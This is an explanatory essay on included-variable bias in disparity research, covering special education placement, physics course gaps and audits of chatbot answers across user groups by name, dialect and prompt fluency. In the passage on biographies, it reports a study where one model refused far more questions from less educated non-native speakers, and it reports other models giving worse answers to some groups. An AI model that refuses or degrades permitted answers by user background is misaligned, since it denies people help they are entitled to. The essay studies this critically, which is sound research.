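Controlling for a test score reversed the gap in special education. In the 2022–23 school year, 18.9% of Black students and 15.6% of White students received special education services. *Are There Too Few Minority Students in Special Education?* (Samuels, 2016) describes how Paul Morgan and George Farkas challenged the usual reading of such figures by arguing that Black and Hispanic students receive these services too rarely. *Replicated Evidence of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Disability Identification* (Morgan, Farkas and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with further national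 data. Penn State, where Morgan then worked, reported that the disparities appeared at every level of achievement and from elementary school to high school.

This may well be right as a description of students with similar test scores and family backgrounds. The dispute is about whether such students have the same need for special education, given that federal rules exclude low achievement caused by poor teaching.

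Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2026), in *IDEA-Aligned Estimates of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education versus Conventional Approaches*, express the problem as two regressions. IDEA is the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, and the first regression makes the comparison that this law implies:

placement = c + g × Black + k × need + error

Nobody can observe need directly, so researchers use achievement and socioeconomic status (SES) instead:

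placement = c′ + g′ × Black + s × SES + b × achievement + error

The first regression's g is the racial difference among students with equal need. If schools respond only to need, g is zero, and the second regression gives

g′ = k × (difference in need between Black and White students with the same SES and achievement)

Their main simulation shows how this difference arises. They assume that 15% of students need special education, whatever their race or SES. In the simulation, a disability lowers achievement by 1 point, and each unit of opportunity to learn raises it by 1 point. They also assume that Black students have half a unit less opportunity than White students of the same SES, for example because of segregated schools.

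1. Among students of the same race and SES, low achievement is weak evidence of a disability. The variance of need is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Differences in opportunity and random influences on the score add 2 to the variance of achievement. A score 1 point lower therefore goes with a chance of disability that is 0.1275/2.1275 = 0.06 higher.
2. Lack of opportunity lowers Black students' average achievement by 0.5 points at any given SES.
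3. If a Black and a White student have the same SES and the same score, the Black student is therefore doing 0.5 points better relative to her own group. Her chance of having a disability is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 lower.
4. Need raises placement by 1 in the simulation, so the second regression finds that schools place Black students 3 percentage points less often, even though they treat equal need equally.

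As in the birth-weight paradox, a Black student's low score is less likely to be due to disability because it has another likely explanation. Souto-Maior and colleagues got the same −3 points when they simulated 20,000 students 500 times, and they note that many published estimates of under-identification are about this large.

They then varied the assumptions one at a time. The error disappears if SES captures all of the racial difference in opportunity, or if disability has no effect on achievement. Roughly halving the random noise in the achievement test increases the error from about 2 points to more than 4, because a more accurate test also reflects unequal opportunity more accurately. Making a score more reliable therefore doesn't fix the error if the score measures the wrong thing.

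How far this undermines the published findings depends on the assumption that disability is equally common among Black and White students. With the same figures, the regression would give about the right answer if need were 3 percentage points more common among Black students than among White students of the same SES. Such a difference is plausible. Souto-Maior and colleagues themselves mention lead exposure, which is more common among Black children and can cause learning difficulties.

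They regard the regression's requirements as much more demanding. In one data set, Black fifth-graders were still 0.56 standard deviations behind after controls for their early environment. Students with disabilities read about 1.2 standard deviations worse than others. If disability explained all of the remaining gap, it would have to be 0.56/1.2, or 47 percentage points, more common among Black students, which is absurd. But the regression only requires achievement and SES to predict need equally well in both groups, which takes a much smaller difference than explaining the whole gap would.

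Souto-Maior and colleagues conclude that the usual regressions cannot show that schools place too few Black students in special education, but they do not claim that schools place too many. This limited conclusion seems right, and it matters because the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 cited research by Morgan and colleagues when it argued against federal rules on racial disparities in special education.

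Morgan and Eric Hengyu Hu have since published *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Learning Disabilities Identification in U.S. Elementary Schools* (2026), which uses national data from 2003 to 2022. According to the University at Albany, they found that schools still identify learning disabilities too rarely among students of colour, although the disparity has narrowed, and found no evidence of over-identification. If they again compared these students with White students of similar achievement, more years of data will not settle the dispute, because the error in the simulation is the same in a sample of any size.

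### Why sensitivity checks can give false reassurance

Researchers who suspect that a regression omits a factor often calculate how strong that factor would have to be to explain the result. Morgan used E-values to defend the special education findings in this way. An E-value measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both race and placement to account for the whole estimate. Oster's method estimates how strongly unmeasured factors would have to be related to race, relative to the controls already in the regression, for the true coefficient to be zero. Researchers commonly treat a ratio above 1 as reassuring.

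Souto-Maior and colleagues calculated the E-value and Oster's ratio for their simulated data, where the correct estimate is always zero. The E-value was about 1.2 when the regression was nearly unbiased and rose to about 1.45 when the error was largest. Larger estimates have higher E-values because they are harder to explain away, and here the whole estimate was error, so a larger error looked more robust. Oster's ratio was about 3 in the main simulation and often far higher in others, with no clear relation to the size of the error.

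Both methods assume the existing controls are sound and look for an omitted variable. The simulation's bias comes from controlling for achievement, a problem called included-variable bias. An auditor who wants to defend a prior-capability score should therefore vary assumptions about the score itself, for example by asking how far it would have to understate group B's skill to hide a gap that matters, and whether an error of that size is plausible.

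### Preparation and results in physics courses

*Mediational effect of prior preparation on performance differences* (Stewart, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,490 students in university physics courses. It compared women with men, students from under-represented ethnic or racial minorities with other students, and students whose parents had no four-year degree with those whose parents had one. The outcomes were the course grade and an end-of-course test of basic mechanics. The prior scores were the mathematics section of a college admission test and the same mechanics test, taken at the start of the course.

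Controlling for both prior scores removed most of the differences for minority and first-generation students. The admission test mattered more for course grades, accounting for 60% of the difference for minority students and 45% for first-generation students. The initial test mattered more for the final mechanics test, accounting for 36% of the difference for minority students and 48% for first-generation students.

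Stewart and colleagues had almost the same result as the auditor but drew a very different conclusion from it. They describe their results as mediation by preparation, and they attribute the preparation gap to unequal schooling, since schools that serve Black and Latino communities often offer fewer advanced courses in mathematics and science. In their view, researchers who report performance gaps without acknowledging such injustices make those injustices worse.

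They also define an equitable course as one that reduces the differences students arrive with, rather than one in which equally prepared students get equal results. A course that only passes on the initial differences would have an adjusted gap of zero and still fail this standard. The makers of a chatbot for learners might reasonably choose the same standard.

The size of the gender gap depended on which outcome was measured. Women and men got similar course grades, but women did worse on the final mechanics test, and the two prior scores left 60% of that difference unexplained. The course may have served women less well in some way that the grades missed, or the test may be biased against them, which other researchers have proposed as one explanation for gender differences on tests of this kind.

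The result also depends on which students are studied. Stewart and colleagues were partly following up work by Salehi and colleagues, who found that differences in final exam results by gender, minority status and parental education were no longer significant after similar controls. The students in Salehi's three samples were very well prepared, with average mathematics scores at the 89th percentile or above, and one sample had only 378 students. Hazari and colleagues studied students from several institutions and found that Black and Latino students still got lower physics grades after controls for admission scores and high school mathematics.

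### What makes a vanished gap more informative

If a gap disappears after controlling for a test score, that is better evidence about a process when people took the test before the process could affect them. This is the main strength of Neal and Johnson's study. When they included people who had taken the AFQT at 19 to 23, the adjusted wage gaps were slightly smaller, as one would expect if discrimination at work or in college had already lowered some of the older people's scores. An auditor should likewise test users before they start using the chatbot. If it has given group B poor answers for six months, those users may have practised less and learned less about writing prompts. A rating of their latest prompts would then partly reflect the treatment the auditor wants to measure.

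Testing people early is not quite enough, because they can react to treatment they expect. Someone who has heard that chatbots struggle with her dialect may never try to learn to use them. The auditor can reduce this problem by testing skills that people had other reasons to learn, such as explaining a problem clearly in their own language.

An auditor also needs evidence, preferably from outside the audit, that the score measures the same thing in both groups. The military study compared AFQT scores with work that observers could mark as done or not done. The special education studies lack such evidence because no independent measure of need shows whether students with equal achievement have equal need. For a chatbot, the auditor could give a sample of users from each group a practical task, such as briefing a human assistant in whichever language they prefer, and check how well the score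 predicts their success.

Even a score that meets all these conditions would not reveal the kind of extra effort that Lang and Manove describe. The auditor should therefore compare how long users in each group spent on each task and how often they had to rephrase a request, as well as the quality of the answers.

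## Experiments that separate the causes of a gap

The regressions in an audit compare people who differ in many ways besides their group. With a language model, an auditor can send the same request twice with one thing changed. She needs many requests because a model's answers vary by chance, but if one version gets worse answers on average, the change is the cause.

If an auditor changes a name or another cue to the user's group, she learns how the user's apparent group affects the model's answers. If she keeps the request the same but makes the English less fluent, she learns how much the answers depend on fluency, which is one way a user's capability can affect them. Neither experiment shows why group B writes less fluently than group A, because she chose how fluent each prompt would be.

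### Telling the model who is asking

The most direct cue is a biography of the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, with and without a biography before each question. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. On the misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than without a biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's drops were small and not significant. Claude refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% without a biography, while the other two models refused these users no more often than usual.

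Differences in users' skill can't explain these results, because no users took part. The questions were identical, so the models must have reacted to the biographies. But the models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effects is now mainly of historical interest. *Who's Asking?* (2025) ran a similar test, placing first-person self-descriptions before factual questions, and also found that they can change whether a model answers correctly.

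Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, and that their model-written biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) gives some reason to suspect exaggeration. It compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories as cues to age, gender and ethnicity, and found that highly explicit cues produced more bias than subtler ones. Biographies are therefore useful for testing whether a model can react to a user's group, but they are a poor way to estimate how much performance real users lose. Tests with biographies may become more realistic as chatbots store more information about their users.

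### Real conversations and swapped names

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used more natural cues in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various language models, and put each one before new questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor. They then compared the answers Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave after conversations with people of different groups. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men.

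The differences could still be small. The largest average gap in recommended starting salaries was just over $400. They also didn't always disadvantage minorities, since both models were more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek medical attention. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so their results don't show which group was better served. They also chose the medical and legal questions that each model was least certain about, where a slight influence is most likely to change the answer.

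The main difficulty in separating causes is that real conversations differ in many ways at once. If Black and White users in the data discussed different topics, or wrote at different lengths or levels of fluency, any of these differences could have affected the later answers.

Changing only the user's name avoids this. In an OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues replayed the first message of real ChatGPT conversations with different names in the chatbot's memory. They used six models, 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, and names typical of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Another model rated the answers on criteria such as accuracy and clarity, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference in quality between the groups of names. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), puts the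 rate of harmful stereotypes at around 0.1% of cases overall and up to about 1% in some areas on older models.

The summary also says that ChatGPT gives "equally high-quality answers" whatever the name suggests. That claim is stronger than a finding of no significant difference and needs support from a confidence interval or an equivalence test. With millions of conversations, the interval may well be narrow.

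Answers of equal quality can still differ between groups. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user asks for five simple projects "for ece". When the user's name was Anthony, only about 5% of the answers were about early childhood education, and the rest were about electrical and computer engineering. When the name was Ashley, the answers were split about evenly. A rater could give both kinds of answer full marks, even though an engineering student named Ashley would often get projects for the wrong field.

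The study has other limits. ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of conversations, and the 66 tasks covered about a third of prompts. The model rater's judgments of stereotypes agreed with people's more than 90% of the time for gender but less often for race. Most importantly for a gap between user groups, every name came with the same wording, so the experiment cannot detect whether a chatbot performs badly on the English that people in group B tend to write.

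### When cues disagree

Different cues to the same group can give opposite results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 14.8 million prompts based on 501 questions about health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race or gender through names, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and also used dialect to signal race.

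With three models and three subjects, there were nine comparisons each for race and gender. In eight of the nine for each trait, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may not be right either, but the direction varies far too much between cues to treat them as interchangeable.

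This is partly because models often don't infer the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when the prompt included an explicit label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. If changing the name has no effect, the model may be fair, or it may not have associated the name with a group.

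A cue can also change a model's answers without the model identifying the user's group. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's, presumably because the model was responding to the wording itself. Cues also change a prompt's reading level. The type of cue explained 45% of the variance in that level, with earlier conversations raising it and dialect lowering it.

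Tonneau and colleagues then regressed the answers on the race the cue signalled, the race the model guessed and the reading level of the prompt. None of the nine coefficients on the signalled race was significant at the 0.1% level. The model's guess and the reading level are mediators, because both are partly results of the cue. Controlling for them removes much of the cue's effect, so the coefficients don't show that the cues had no effect. Tonneau and colleagues don't claim that they do, and conclude instead that models respond more to the race they infer than to the race the researcher meant to signal.

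### Dialect in a shopping chatbot

Dialect can reveal a user's group and also make a prompt harder for a model to process. In their audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, Harvey and colleagues found a failure that seems to come entirely from the difficulty of processing the prompt. They used a rule-based program to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five dialects, and made some versions less formal or added typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

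When a question about a particular product contained the verb "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the question left the verb out, as African American English and Singaporean English often do, Rufus failed 69% of the time (25 of 36), searching for other products instead of answering. Amazon could fix this by training Rufus on questions that omit the verb, even without knowing whether Rufus reacts to race.

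Harvey and colleagues warn that an experiment with machine-written dialect shows bias against a kind of text, not against people, because real speakers may write to a chatbot differently. The program that rewrote their standard English prompts in each dialect also changed them much less for some dialects than for others. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, so the lack of a significant gap for that dialect is weak evidence against bias.

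Using text by real people creates a different problem. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had paired with standard English versions. The workers had also made the tweets more formal and removed swear words, so in more than 10% of the pairs the original contained more swearing. A model that responds badly to swearing would seem biased against the dialect.

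*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) controls for a model's capability on each question by testing, in dialect, only the questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy in African American English and Singaporean English fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 to 20 on another. These drops were larger than those on the full set of questions.

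Chance could account for some of the extra drop. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, and an auditor repeats only the questions it got right, it will get about 10% of them wrong the second time even if the wording is unchanged. Unless the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the auditor should also repeat the standard English version and compare the dialect results with the results of that repeat.

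### Changing the fluency of a prompt

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to testing whether gaps arise through prompt quality. They translated each Chinese prompt into English up to 14 times, at assigned levels of fluency, and got 190,911 usable versions. They then had 34 open-weight models answer the same random sample of 5,000.

They found gains of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each extra point on one dimension of fluency. The regression included content, vocabulary, language use and mechanics, but left out organization because it overlapped too much with the others. A prompt one point lower on all four included dimensions would be expected to get an answer 0.26 to 0.46 points worse, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an improvement of about 0.21 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, the loss would be 6.5 to 11.5 points, compared with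 a raw gap of 6 points in the hypothetical audit.

A model judged the answers. On a sample of 100, its ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.55 with the average ratings of two people. If the judge's errors are random, they make the estimates less precise without biasing them. They would matter more if the judge gave higher ratings to polished language, because models tend to reproduce the vocabulary and organization of the prompt. As a sensible precaution, the judge saw a good translation of the request instead of the prompt the answering model had received, so it could not mark an answer down for the prompt's clumsy English.

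Zhou and colleagues assigned fluency levels at random, but their main regression uses another model's ratings of how fluent the prompts turned out to be, so it loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Since most of the sampled versions come from different requests, some requests may have received both lower ratings and worse answers because they were vague in the original Chinese. A regression on the assigned levels would avoid this problem.

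They ran a further check on three models, using pairs of prompts with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but organization made almost no difference, and better language use was associated with slightly worse answers. The main regression also controls for answer length. If less fluent prompts get shorter answers that are worse because they leave things out, this control hides part of the harm.

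Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that prompt quality can be a mediator. If an auditor adds a prompt rating to the regression and the gap disappears, the auditor may therefore have found how the chatbot fails non-native speakers.

The experiment covers only writing tasks, prompts translated from Chinese and the model's first answer. Users can often get a better answer by explaining again, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the extra time and effort are also a burden.

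### Two studies of people working with AI

Experiments with human participants can test the effect of having an AI system at all. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Everyone answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The researchers randomly gave some people in each group an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

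Without the assistant, the more educated group did 0.548 standard deviations better. The assistant improved the work of the less educated group by 1.242 standard deviations and that of the more educated group by 0.834, so the gap fell to 0.139. In a regression with an interaction, this is

performance = 0.548 × more educated + 1.242 × assistant − 0.408 × (more educated × assistant) + error

where zero is the average of the less educated group without the assistant. The claim that AI narrowed the gap on this task rests on the random assignment of the assistant, and is therefore causal. It doesn't require education to be a cause. As Holland recommended for race, education only identifies the people for whom the treatment works best.

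An auditor who saw only the people with the assistant would find the less educated group 0.139 standard deviations behind, and might blame the assistant for a gap it had greatly reduced. Nearly equal results with the assistant also didn't mean equal skill. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away for some follow-up questions, the less educated people who had used it were 0.200 standard deviations behind their more educated counterparts.

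The explanation for the remaining gap is less certain. Cruces and colleagues found from the chat logs that more educated people used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts. But nobody was randomly assigned to write detailed prompts, so the people who wrote them may also have been better at the task for other reasons.

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) rely on this weaker kind of evidence for their main claim in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. They taught 318 university students game theory or Python programming, and randomly gave two-thirds of them access to GPT while they studied. All the students then took an exam without GPT. Among those who had studied with it, students from higher-ranked universities and students with more prior knowledge scored higher. They were also more likely to attempt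 problems before asking GPT, or to check and correct its answers.

Yi and colleagues regressed exam scores on each measure of background, then added an indicator for this more active way of studying. The coefficients show how many more exam points went with a one-level step up on a background measure, from low to middle or from middle to high.

| Course and background | Background alone | With learning behaviour added | Share "accounted for" |
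|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory, university ranking | 1.765 | 1.524 | 13.7% |
| Game theory, prior knowledge | 1.212 | 0.983 | 18.9% |
| Python, university ranking | 2.235 | 1.552 | 30.5% |
| Python, prior knowledge | 2.753 | 1.881 | 31.7% |

The abstract describes the associations between background and results as substantially weakened or eliminated. "Eliminated" must refer to the Python course, where the coefficients were no longer significant after the adjustment. But about 70% of each coefficient remained, and only 54 Python students had access to GPT, so the loss of significance has more to do with the small sample than with how much background matters.

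"Accounts for" describes the same arithmetic as in the auditor's regression. The researchers assigned access to GPT at random, but the students chose how to use it. Students who already know more may both spot GPT's mistakes more easily and do better in the exam, without one causing the other. Yi and colleagues say in their methods that the decomposition is associational. Testing whether the behaviour matters would require teaching a randomly chosen group of students to attempt each problem first and check the answers. Even if it did matter, background could still be a cause by influencing behaviour. Yi and colleagues worry that AI could widen existing inequalities in this way.

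### A two-by-two experiment for the hypothetical audit

In the hypothetical audit, group B's answers are 6 points worse, its scores are 0.6 standard deviations lower, and the group term is zero. Worse schooling, region, a hidden penalty or a biased grader could each explain these numbers. Suppose that the score rates how fluently users write their prompts. An experiment that varies a group cue and fluency separately can then rule out some of the explanations:

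1. The auditor collects 500 real requests from users in both groups.
2. She writes each request in two ways, as an average group A user would and as an average group B user would. Both versions contain the same facts, but their fluency scores differ by 0.6 standard deviations.
3. She sends each version once with a name typical of group A in the chatbot's memory and once with a name typical of group B. This makes four conversations per request.
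4. People who see a plain summary of the request, but neither the name nor the prompt, mark the answers from 0 to 100.

The regression is

quality = a + c × B name + f × less fluent + i × (B name × less fluent) + error

Here c is the effect of the name when the prompt is fluent, f is the effect of less fluent writing when the name is typical of group A, and i is any further effect of the two together.

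The ordinary audit mostly compares fluent prompts from group A with less fluent prompts from group B, which are only two of the four combinations of group and fluency. The first three hypothetical results below all match the audit's averages of 70 and 64 for these two combinations but differ in the other two.

| Result | A name, fluent | A name, less fluent | B name, fluent | B name, less fluent |
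|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fluency matters | 70 | 64 | 70 | 64 |
| Both matter | 70 | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| Only the combination matters | 70 | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| Neither matters | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

**Only fluency matters.** The model does not react to the name, and human graders who cannot tell who wrote the prompt still find a 6-point difference, so grader bias does not explain it. The result supports worse schooling and region equally as explanations for the lower fluency of group B's prompts, because it doesn't show why they are less fluent.

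One form of the hidden penalty also remains possible. The capability score may be lower for group B because of harmless features of its writing, such as dialect spellings, and the model may give worse answers to prompts with the same features. To check, the auditor can add a version of each prompt that is fluent except for those spellings. If the model's answers to this version score 66 points instead of 70, the spellings lower its performance by 4 points.

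**Both the name and the writing matter.** The hidden penalty predicts this result. The model takes off 4 points for the name, and group B's less fluent writing lowers performance by only 2 points. The score must also be faulty, since a difference of 0.6 standard deviations should have lowered performance by 6 points. Schooling or region may explain the 2 points but cannot explain the whole gap.

**Only the combination matters.** The model penalizes group B's users only when they write less fluently, and this is also a hidden penalty. If the auditor left out the interaction between name and writing, she would report that each lowered performance by 3 points and wrongly conclude that fluent users in group B were penalized too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers, although two separate effects added together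 could also produce that pattern.

**If neither the name nor fluency matters**, the model isn't penalizing the name, and schooling and region cannot have caused the gap through fluency. A biased grader is then the most likely cause. The auditor can test this by asking the original grader to mark the same answers with the names and prompts visible. If the grader scores group B 6 points lower on answers the other markers rated equally, the grader's bias explains the gap. If not, the cause must be something the experiment held fixed, such as which facts users include in their requests.

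The experiment can be fairly precise because it compares each request with itself. If marks for the same request have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the effects are similar across requests, the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points for the average effect of the name and about ±1.8 points for the interaction. The interval for the group term in the audit of 400 users was ±3 points.

An auditor should repeat the experiment with several cues and report each result separately, because results differed so much between cues in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. She should also ask the model to guess the user's group. If the model never connects a name with group B, finding no effect for that name is little evidence about how the model treats users it does identify as members of group B.

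To distinguish schooling from region, she would still have to compare real users from the two groups within each region. But a company may not need to know which is responsible before it acts. It could have the chatbot restate the user's request clearly before answering in a randomly chosen set of real conversations. If this improves the answers by 1 point in group A and 5 points in group B, as in the earlier example of an editor, the gap falls from 6 points to 2.
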